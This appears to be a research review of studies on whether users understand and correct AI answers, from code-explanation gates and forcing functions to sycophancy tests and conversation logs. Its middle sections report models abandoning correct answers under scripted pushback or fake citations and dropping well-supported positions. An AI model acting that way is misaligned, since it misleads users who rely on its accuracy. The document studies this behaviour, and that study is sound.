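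1. The participant asks Claude for some code and clicks "Apply" to add it to the program.
2. VibeCheck blocks any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters. If the participant tries to get around it by editing the file directly, it undoes the edit.
3. A window asks the participant to explain the code's causal logic and how it handles state updates. A program's state is the data it keeps track of while it runs, such as the courses a student has picked.
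4. GPT-4o scores the explanation on the SOLO rubric. If it earns less than a 3, the participant gets guiding questions and tries again, as often as it takes.

Everyone then tried, without AI, to repair the fault that made courses vanish.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build score (average share of 12 automated tests passed) | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
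| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate hardly affected the quality of what people built. It added about 16 minutes to their work, but they still finished well before the people without AI. Far more of them could repair the fault than could people who had used AI freely. The 38-point gap is imprecise because each group had 26 people (it could plausibly be roughly 14 to 63 points), but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

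The 26 people with the gate met it 172 times, an average of 6.6 times each, and made 412 attempts to explain their code, or 2.4 per gate. The most common number of attempts was two, so one round of guiding questions was often enough. If every gate ended in a pass, GPT-4o rejected 240 explanations, of which about 150 were the tautologies described earlier. VibeCheck stored the length and score of each explanation but not its text, so it is unclear how Sankaranarayanan identified the tautologies. One participant who relied on tautologies ran out of time on the repair.

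### Did the gate give away the answer?

Every gate question was about state updates, the kind of code that contained the fault. Two of the sample explanations used to calibrate the judge also describe the two safeguards that Sankaranarayanan later removed. The one that scores 3 describes how the program waits for the database to confirm an enrollment before updating the list of courses, and the one that scores 5 describes how it undoes the change if the request fails. Participants who gave similar explanations had therefore described these safeguards before they were removed.

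Of the gated participants who repaired the fault, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan treats this as evidence for the gate, but people would say the same if it had just given them a hint. A fault in the code that detects clashing courses would have been a fairer test, because the gate's standard question did not point to it and, in ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which part of a program will break.

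The gate also did several things at once. It slowed people down, made them reread the code, had them explain it, and gave them guidance from a second AI model. Sankaranarayanan argues that the gate was the only difference between the two AI groups, but concedes that the interruption itself may have helped. To separate these effects, a trial would need one group that waits just as long without explaining anything and another that reads the guiding questions without answering them.

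The comparison with people who worked without AI is harder to interpret. They passed 65% of the tests but had met only 42% of the requirements, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It reports that everyone who used AI had a working enrollment system before the fault was introduced, but does not report this for the group without AI, so some of them may have had a different or smaller program to repair. Their own earlier mistakes may also have helped them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), five participants said that their errors while writing code had given them a sense of where to look for faults later.

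### The "epistemic debt" formula

Sankaranarayanan uses the term "epistemic debt" for the gap between what people can build with AI and what they can fix without it, and calculates it for each group:

epistemic debt = build score − repair rate

- Free use of AI: 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3
- AI with the gate: 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6
- No AI: 65.2 − 69.2 = −4.0

The idea is sensible, but it doesn't make sense to subtract the repair rate from the build score, because they are percentages of different things. The build score is the average share of tests that a group's programs passed, while the repair rate is the share of people who fixed one particular fault. An easier fault would have lowered every group's debt without anyone understanding their program better.

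The formula also lowers a group's debt when its programs are worse. According to the paper, the gate reduced epistemic debt by 41.7 points, but 3.3 of those points come from the gated group's programs being slightly worse. If those programs had passed no tests and the group had still made as many repairs, its debt would have been −61.5, the best result in the trial, so the repair rates alone are more informative.

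### Consultants and contractors

Six people who used AI freely still completed the repair. They had asked Claude for explanations an average of 4.2 times per session, compared with 0.4 times for the 20 who failed. Sankaranarayanan says the successful users treated the AI as a consultant, asking, for example, why it had used a certain function. The others treated it as a contractor, giving it orders ("Make the button blue") and rarely scrolling through the code before applying it.

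This is again the distinction between active and passive use, and it fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who asked about concepts did well on the quiz. But people in both studies chose how to work, so better programmers may simply have asked more questions.

Some people make sure they understand an AI's answer before they use it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who rewrote code from an AI and "made sure I understood it before I used it." VibeCheck is meant for people who wouldn't do this unprompted. They can still tell the AI what to do, but they have to explain the result before they can use it.

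### Restating a chatbot's answers

VibeCheck's participants had to explain code. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried teach-back with ordinary answers. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates to one of four chatbots, three of which were modes of a system called Deep3:

| Mode | What the chatbot did |
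|---|---|
| Standard | Gave a full answer |
| Restating | Gave an answer, asked the person to explain what they had understood, and corrected them |
| Contrast | Added counterarguments and questions about plausible alternatives |
| Guided hints | Led the person toward the solution in steps, and gave it only if they pressed a button |

Participants spent a few minutes learning an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answer. The table shows how many standard deviations each mode's grades were above the standard chatbot's, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

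| Mode | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | 0.74 (p = 0.07) | 0.70 (p = 0.10) |
| Contrast | 0.32 (p = 0.97) | 0.74 (p = 0.08) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (p = 0.25) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

Only the guided hints produced a significant improvement, and only on the puzzle. Restating came close to significance on both tasks. An advantage of 0.7 standard deviations would be large if real, but a trial with about 21 people per group can easily miss an effect of that size, so the result for restating is better described as uncertain than as a failure.

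Eleftheriou and colleagues emphasize users' confidence. After the concept task, people with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged only 1.90 out of 3 on the question. Those who restated the answers rated their understanding at 4.32 and averaged 2.36. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the standard group's confidence was 91 and its grade 63, while the restating group's confidence was 83 and its grade 79. The gap between confidence and grade was therefore 28 points in the standard group and 4 in the restating group. About two thirds of that reduction came from higher grades, but the improvement in grades was not statistically significant. The paper sometimes compares standard chatbot users' confidence about the concept with their grade on the puzzle, which makes that chatbot look worse.

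These averages show that the restating group as a whole was about as confident as its grades justified, but not that individual members could tell when they had misunderstood. If everyone in a group rated their understanding at 80, and half earned 100 and half earned 60, the averages would match even though their confidence didn't predict who did better. To check an AI model's answers sensibly, a user needs to know when their own understanding is poor.

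The modes also differed in ways other than teaching method, any of which could have affected the grades. The standard chatbot gave long answers, while the others usually kept to a paragraph or two and had buttons for summaries and quizzes. The guided hints had a further advantage on the puzzle, because people who have to work out a solution practice what the question then tests.

### Deciding before the AI answers

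In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested simpler ways to make people think, which they called cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs keep doctors from settling on their first guess. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

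Each participant used two versions of the system. In some versions, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

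The forcing versions helped people correct the AI, but people using them still did much worse on its mistakes than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all the meals barely changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing versions and 72% without them. The forcing versions seem to have reduced over-reliance somewhat but slightly increased under-reliance.

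The three forcing versions did not differ significantly. The experiment was too small to show that they work equally well, but a 30-second wait could be as effective as making people commit to an answer. That possibility makes the lack of a control for delay in the VibeCheck trial more of a problem.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, the first group improved from 2% to 11% at choosing both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement. The second group's change, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. The researchers worry that forcing functions could widen the gap between the groups. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to replace (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so both caught more of the AI's mistakes.

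### Explanations put as questions

Making people wait or decide first gives them time to think but no direction, which a question can provide. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 210 people judge whether statements were logically valid. Some got an AI's verdict with an ordinary explanation, some got the explanation as a question, and some got no help. The questions made people better at recognizing flawed statements than either alternative, and more interested in checking other sources.

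For the disease test, such a question might be "If the test catches 90% of ill people, does it follow that 90% of those who test positive are ill?" A user has to examine the faulty step to answer it.

But someone has to know which step to ask about. A model that has confused the two percentages is unlikely to generate a question about whether one follows from the other. A second model might, if it doesn't make the same error. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents such questions as a design pattern, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

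An explanation can also address the user's likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes explanations that compare the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably have given. For the disease test, such an explanation would show why the figure is 9% and not the 90% that many people expect. These explanations improved people's own decision-making more than one-sided ones did, without reducing the accuracy of their decisions. They inspired the contrast mode in Deep3.

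### Seven ways to engage people with AI-written code

The study most comparable to VibeCheck had less encouraging results. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested seven techniques on 82 programming students. Each student solved four tasks, either with one of the techniques or with only the AI's code and explanation, and then wrote two similar programs without AI.

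In one technique, much like an explanation gate, the AI showed its code and asked three to five questions about parts of it, which the student had to answer before using the code. After three failed attempts at a question, the correct answer appeared. Students said this made them think, but one complained that it helped them understand "just little bits" of the code.

None of the seven techniques led to significantly better programs than the plain version. The best result came from Lead-and-Reveal, in which the AI hid its code, asked what each step should do, and revealed the code line by line as the student answered. Those students averaged 58% on the test, compared with 32% for the plain version, but each group had only about ten people.

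Another technique gave students practice in correcting an AI by planting three or four errors in the code that they had to find and fix. Students found this significantly more frustrating than the plain version, and many said the errors confused them. Practice in catching mistakes may work badly for people who don't yet know what correct code looks like.

The researchers then improved two of the techniques and had 42 other students try both, along with the plain version. Both improved techniques required students to give short explanations in their own words. In one, students also traced how the code ran and predicted the values it would produce.

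| | Plain version | Lead-and-Reveal | Tracing and explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score | 57.6% | 55.0% | 64.3% |
| Average time on the task | 7.8 min | 14.3 min | 20.9 min |
| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The scores again did not differ significantly, and Lead-and-Reveal went from best to worst. Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal made students' confidence more accurate, because only its correlation was statistically significant. But the difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.16 could easily be chance in a group this size.

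The results may differ from VibeCheck's because the trials tested different things. VibeCheck's participants repaired the program they had just explained, while these students had to use the ideas in other code. Explaining a piece of code may help people understand that code without making them much better programmers. VibeCheck was also stricter, since it never revealed the answer. Its question about state updates may also have given it an advantage that a general gate wouldn't have.

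### Which trials measured correction

| Trial | Measured understanding? | Measured correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Seely and colleagues | Yes, with a quiz | No |
| Sankaranarayanan | Only through the gate's scores | Yes, but people knew there was a fault |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Yes, with graded answers | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues | No | Yes, of wrong AI suggestions |
| Danry and colleagues | No | Partly, because people had to spot flawed statements |
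| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Indirectly, through programming without AI | No |

None of these trials deliberately had people explain a wrong AI answer before they could accept it. VibeCheck's participants explained code that mostly worked, and the people who saw the AI's wrong suggestions about meals didn't have to explain anything. The trials therefore can't show whether explaining an answer makes people more or less likely to notice its errors.

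This matters for how designers word a gate. VibeCheck asks users to explain the code's causal logic, which presupposes that the code works. If Koehler is right that explaining a claim makes people more confident in it, such a gate could help people understand correct code but also make them more likely to accept mistakes. Asking "What would make this wrong?" might avoid the problem. Researchers could easily test this by planting errors in half of the code and giving each wording to half of the participants.

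### Time, annoyance and gaming

The typical participant with the VibeCheck gate spent 14.2 minutes on it, or about two minutes each time it appeared. Counting the whole difference in building time, the gate added about 43 minutes across the group for each additional person who could make the repair. That time is well spent if somebody has to maintain the program without AI for years, but not if nobody will use the program next week or if an AI could find and fix the fault by itself.

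At first, 72% of the participants who had the gate called it annoying or an obstacle. In the meal experiment, people corrected the AI best when using the versions they liked and trusted least. If developers let users turn such measures off, many probably will.

Deep3 avoided this problem, as workload and trust did not differ significantly among its four modes. This may only be because its requests were easy to ignore. People in the restating mode gave only about one explanation per task, and some were unsure whether they had to respond. In the contrast mode, people saw an average of about 2.5 quizzes per task and answered 0.8.

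Better wording might reduce the annoyance. The surgeons in the consent trial put the burden on themselves by saying they wanted to make sure they had explained things well, whereas VibeCheck's window began with "Wait!" and put it on the user. Explaining still takes time however the request is worded, and even clinicians often skip teach-back. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of internal medicine residents said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

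People who resent a gate will look for ways around it, such as writing tautologies or having an AI write their explanations. If the gate reveals the answer after three tries, users can get past it by typing anything three times. Someone who meets a gate 30 times a day will soon learn how little they have to write.

One remedy is to use gates less often. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and Sankaranarayanan suggests asking for less as learners become more competent. Both would save time and goodwill. But software that intervenes only when an AI's answer is likely to be wrong has to predict which answers those are, and it will let through the mistakes it fails to predict.

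## How models respond when users challenge them

Explaining an answer in their own words may show users that something is wrong with it, but someone still has to correct it. In the experiments on wrong answers, many people never objected. An objection corrects the model only if the model changes wrong answers and keeps right ones. Researchers test this with objections that are scripted or written by another model. No human users take part, so these tests measure correction but not users' comprehension.

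### What a challenge does to right and wrong answers

Two rates describe how a model responds when a user challenges its answers. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it changes to right ones, and the abandonment rate is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, with a correction rate of 60% and an abandonment rate of 30%. It is twice as likely to fix a mistake as to drop a right answer, so it seems worth challenging. But it has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix:

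| What the user challenges | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Everything | 24 | 12 | 68 |
| 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones | 1.2 | 8.4 | about 87 |

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, works out when it pays to challenge everything. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *c* the correction rate and *k* the abandonment rate, the share of right answers changes by

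(1 − a) × c − a × k

This is positive only when *a* is below c / (c + k). In the example, that threshold is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%, and the model is at 80%.

The formula extends easily to users who choose what to challenge. If they challenge a share *h* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones, they gain when

h × (1 − a) × c > f × a × k

Users need to be more selective about which answers they challenge when a model is more accurate. In the example, they have to be more than twice as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. If the model got 95 of 100 answers right and the two rates stayed the same, they would have to be more than 9.5 times as likely.

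Understanding should help with this. Someone who can redo the count in the disease-test example has a reason to challenge an answer of 90% but not one of 9%. Real users may be less selective than the one in the table, and even experts sometimes mark a model's correct answers as errors. The example also assumes that users adopt the model's last answer, but someone who knows the right answer can keep it even if the model doesn't change its own.

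### "Are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged them with one of five short lines. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by about 8 points and "I don't think so, are you sure?" by 23, although neither line gives a reason to doubt the answer.

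Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell 6 points because about 88% of its original answers were right. Changing a wrong answer doesn't always correct it either, since a model can switch to another wrong option.

Those models are long out of date, and they had little room to reason because they could write at most 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Their typical reply to a challenge was 36 words long. Lee found that the token limit makes a big difference for small models. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B fixed 12% of its wrong answers to general-knowledge and academic questions when challenged, and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43% and abandoned 14%, which raised its accuracy from 66% to about 72%. The challenge apparently prompted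 it to check its answer, which required more tokens.

Two other small models, tested in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), did much worse. When challenged, they abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and fixed only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, challenging every answer these models give would help only if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right to begin with.

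Users also can't tell from a model's tone whether it has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another small model that Lee tested, began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 20% of its right answers.

### Does it help to give reasons?

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. They challenged each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. In each case, exactly one of the two answers was correct.

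| Objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Formal, half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Adding reasons to a formal objection roughly doubled the correction rate, but it also nearly tripled the abandonment rate, even though all the reasoning in those cases led to a wrong answer. A user who explains well can therefore talk a model out of a correct answer. In the disease-test example, a fluent argument for 90% might lead a model to drop the correct answer of 9%.

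Kim and Khashabi conclude that more reasoning leads to better outcomes, because it raised the correction rate by more points than the abandonment rate. This holds for their sample, where about half of the original answers were wrong, but not necessarily when most answers are right. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a user disputes all of them with full reasoning, the model abandons about 36 right answers and corrects 13 wrong ones. If the user gives only an answer, the model abandons 13 and corrects six. Reasons make an objection more persuasive whether or not it is correct, so they mainly help users who are already good at choosing what to challenge.

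The quality of the reasoning made some difference. An AI judge scored a sample of the arguments on a 25-point scale. On average, the objection scored 0.9 points higher than the model's own reasoning when the model gave in, and 2.6 points lower when the model kept its answer.

The most effective objection, "The answer should be C", gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute its effectiveness to its casual, assertive style. But the formal objections, unlike this one, also told the model to consider its earlier analysis, and a model may treat such a blunt statement as an instruction.

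A longer argument isn't necessarily more persuasive. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models arguments for wrong answers that no user claimed to believe. One-sentence arguments made the models abandon 48% of their right answers on average, and ten-sentence arguments 50%. The rate varied far more between models, from 17.5% to 97.3%, and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1. In Kim and Khashabi's test, half of the reasoning may have persuaded models less than all of it because the cuts left gaps in the argument, whereas a one-sentence argument can be complete.

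*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models on mathematics and medical questions, with objections that ranged from plain disagreement to a made-up citation. The made-up citations caused the most changes from right to wrong. Overall, models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. *SycEval* counts both as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Both percentages are shares of all cases, whereas a correction rate is a share of the initially wrong answers and an abandonment rate is a share of the initially right ones.

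Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that, apart from any difference in evidence, SycEval's stronger objections also name an alternative answer, while its weaker ones often don't. In their tests on three small models, naming an answer made the model 14 to 50 points more likely to end up with the answer the user wanted. Naming an answer can't explain why reasons worked in Kim and Khashabi's formal objections, since all of those named one.

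Asking the model to compare the two answers, instead of objecting to its answer, suits users who aren't sure whether they or the model are right. When Kim and Khashabi showed the models both answers side by side, without presenting one as a user's objection, the models abandoned 31% of their right answers on average and fixed 56% of their wrong ones. A fully reasoned objection led the models to fix more wrong answers but also to abandon more right ones.

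### How newer models respond

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models also respond to apparent evidence. They took questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer much more often when it supposedly came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when the user only said they believed it. For most of the models, a user's report that a lookup tool had given that answer was nearly as effective, even though the models could not check the report.

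Some models rarely change their answers, whether or not they should. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. A user with a good reference may therefore find Opus harder to correct, even though it looks far more dependable in the first comparison.

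Two models that often change their answers may do so for different reasons. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave several models arithmetic problems and compared their replies to an objection with their replies when simply asked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% after most polite objections. At least 85% of those recalculations ended with the right answer. When a user said they were fairly confident of the opposite answer, it changed wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without redoing the calculation, and changed right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

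Models also react differently to how a user phrases an objection. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often when a user stated the opposite view and 22 points more often when a user mildly questioned the answer. Most of the models in this study ran with reasoning switched off, so they might check their answers more carefully in normal use.

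In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user exchanged ten messages with each of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and pressed for a favored conclusion, such as that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. According to an AI judge, the models dropped a well-supported position under pressure in 33% of these conversations on average. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this, so it probably happens less often in everyday use.

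The judge found no case where a model refused to change its view when the user supplied good evidence. This seems to conflict with the result for Opus 5, but Opus 5 wasn't among the eight models, and evidence that a user can describe in conversation may be more convincing than a note that an expert prefers option C.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI writes in its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, that a model may sympathize with a user's view but should not change its position just to agree. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest even when that may be unwelcome, match its confidence to the evidence, and own its mistakes. It also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

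These aims require both a low abandonment rate and a high correction rate, and training for the first can damage the second. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports tests on four open models, using two kinds of training and a method that adjusts a model's internal activity. Making the models yield less to unsupported objections often made them less likely to accept real evidence. Shapira and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simply instructed models not to be sycophantic. A developer who measures only how often a model gives in would count such a model as improved, even though it also resists valid corrections.

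When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to prioritize accuracy, the models gave in to pressure in 5% of conversations, down from 33%, with no recorded refusals to accept good evidence. But they more often ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings.

A model can keep the right answer without helping users judge for themselves. If a user insists that the answer to the disease question is 90% and the model only repeats "about 9%", the user has to choose between two numbers. It would be more useful for the model to ask about the faulty step, with a question like those Danry and colleagues tested.

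## Evidence from everyday use and from expert readers

In those tests, the simulated users always objected. Real users have to decide whether an answer deserves an objection, and conversation logs give some idea of how often they think it does. But the logs contain no tests of comprehension, and the researchers who analyzed them did not check which of the models' answers were right.

### How often users question an answer

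Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The researchers began with 24 behaviors that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller had identified with the company as signs of skilled AI use. They could look for only 11, because the rest happen outside the conversation (for example, being honest about AI's role in a piece of work). After removing greetings and small talk, they had Claude Sonnet 4 mark each behavior as present or absent in each conversation, so one mild question counted as much as a long argument.

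| Share of conversations in which users | All | With follow-up | Without follow-up | Claude made a finished product | Claude made none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out missing context | 20.3% | 22.8% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | not given | not given | 5.5% | 9.2% |

"Follow-up" means the user built on earlier messages to refine the work, instead of accepting the first response and moving on. A finished product is a document, a program or something similar.

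Users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16% of conversations. It is hard to say whether that is often enough. If the reasoning was sound in 95% of conversations, questioning it in 16% would be plenty, but only if users picked the right ones. Anthropic also describes the behavior in two ways, as questioning reasoning that doesn't hold up and as asking the model to explain its rationale. The first is a challenge, but people may ask for an explanation out of curiosity, without doubting the answer.

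Users were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning in conversations with follow-up. Part of this link comes from the definitions, since a user who questions the reasoning has not simply taken the first response. Longer conversations also give people more chances to object. If 3.2% of messages questioned the reasoning, the share of six-message conversations with at least one such message would be

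1 − (1 − 0.032)⁶ ≈ 0.18

This is close to the rate in the conversations with follow-up, so a difference in length could explain the whole gap. Anthropic says the link is only a correlation, but still advises users to treat the first response as a starting point and ask follow-up questions. That may be good advice, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 percentage points less often when it made a finished product. The drop is small, but with this many conversations it is unlikely to be chance (the true drop is probably between 1 and 5 points). It is also surprising, because users followed up in 94.1% of the conversations that produced something and 84.5% of the others, and more follow-up should mean more questioning.

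One explanation is that people assume a polished document or a working program is finished. Another is that they care less about accuracy when designing a web page than when asking about the law. They may also check the work outside the conversation, by running a program, looking up a figure in a textbook or fixing a mistake in their own copy. The logs don't record these checks, and they are especially likely to miss checks on finished products, because people take these away to use them.

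Anthropic called the Index a baseline and planned to compare new users with experienced ones, but it doesn't seem to have published a second edition by early December 2026. The closest thing to a follow-up is its March 2026 Economic Index, in which Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude longer were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned to use it better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. Their higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean that they are better at catching bad responses.

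### Checking and challenging in public logs

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that AI companies' analyses are often designed to answer their own questions, while the public datasets available to everyone else lean toward casual use. Biswas and Lin (2026) used two of those datasets, ShareChat and WildChat, in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. They had a language model label 489,283 user messages that followed answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

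They separated two behaviors that the AI Fluency Index partly combines. Checking means asking for a source, the basis for a claim, or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?" Challenging means disputing the answer or proposing a different one. In about three quarters of the messages, users were responding to a claim or recommendation they could have checked, and they checked or challenged it in 28.7% of those messages.

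This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because it is a share of replies, not of conversations. It also leaves out everyone who read an answer and never replied, many of whom presumably accepted it. The label for accepting an answer covers anyone who carries on without a visible check or challenge. A user who checks an answer elsewhere will therefore usually count as accepting it if they find it was right, but may come back and count as challenging it if they find it was wrong. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of those for checking and 92% of those for challenging, but this review could not show how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

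The chatbots gave users few sources to check. Of the answers that drew these replies, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The datasets may not preserve every source that users saw. Still, someone who wants to check a claim that "research shows" something often has to ask the chatbot that made it.

Users tended to check and challenge more after answers that expressed uncertainty, and this tendency was slightly stronger for checking. This is some evidence about the effect of tone, which the experiments on wrong answers hardly tested. However, a chatbot may express uncertainty mostly about hard questions, and users might scrutinize those answers regardless of the wording.

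Biswas and Lin also asked whether questioning one answer makes a user more likely to question the next. Some conversations contained much more checking and challenging than others, but once the researchers accounted for these differences, they found little such effect. This suggests that, from the start, some users are more critical or some topics attract more scrutiny. It is also another reason to doubt that users become more critical as a conversation continues.

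### Years of practice with AI available

Conversation logs cover too short a period to show whether using AI changes what people can do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examines this question using practice records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users practice there and enter contests that give them a rating, as in chess.

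Codeforces records every program that people submit, but not whether they used AI to write it. Yao therefore looked for a pattern that AI use might leave in practice sessions: solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after a failure. The study then compared people who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, with people who had not. The table shows how many more or fewer rating points people gained after ChatGPT's release for each one-unit increase in the pattern (about two thirds of a standard deviation).

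| First rated contest | Not on the elite rosters | On the elite rosters |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −10.7 | −0.2 |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23.1 | +13.7 |

Only the second and third figures in the middle column differ significantly from zero. Yao interprets this to mean that some people use AI to support their practice and others use it instead of practicing, and that the elite contests' qualifying rounds eliminate the second kind. In the ICPC finals, people from the newest group whose practice had moved further toward the pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8, though this estimate is based on only 67 people.

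It is unclear whether the pattern reflects AI use. At the same stage of their careers, people who started after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021 were no more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt than people who started in the two and a half years before. The newest group did better on first attempts than the oldest group, but its advantage was largest on difficult problems and absent on the easiest ones, which AI would have handled best. Yao reports both findings and accepts that AI alone does not explain the change in practice. The contrast between the groups also depends on leaving out people who were less active on the site. When the analysis included them, the pattern predicted smaller rating gains among the elite competitors too.

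The records are relevant because they show people making fewer quick retries, and so spending less time finding their own mistakes. They don't measure whether people understood or corrected an AI's answers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who used AI also ran into fewer errors, and they did worst on debugging questions. Yao's results are compatible with a similar loss over several years, but they are too uncertain to establish one.

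### What users say they do

Surveys can cover the checking that logs miss, although they depend on people describing their own habits accurately. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly young students of technical subjects, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. That seems to conflict with the logs, but the figures measure different things:

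| Behavior | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Checked facts, in Anthropic's logs | 8.7% | Conversations |
| Checked or challenged a claim, in Biswas and Lin's logs | 28.7% | Replies to claims users could check |
| Say they double-check before acting, in Pyae's survey | 67% | People |
| Say they feel comfortable telling the chatbot it is wrong, in the same survey | 74% | People |

A person can honestly say that they double-check answers but do so in only one conversation out of ten, because most answers aren't important enough to act on. Being comfortable correcting a chatbot also doesn't help a user who hasn't noticed the mistake. The survey therefore suggests that most of these users were willing to object, but not that they could tell when they should.

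Pyae found no link between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they said they double-checked (a correlation of 0.01, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.17). Without the five people who gave the same answer to every item, the correlation was −0.12, still not significant. A weak tendency for people who trusted chatbots more to check less could easily have gone undetected.

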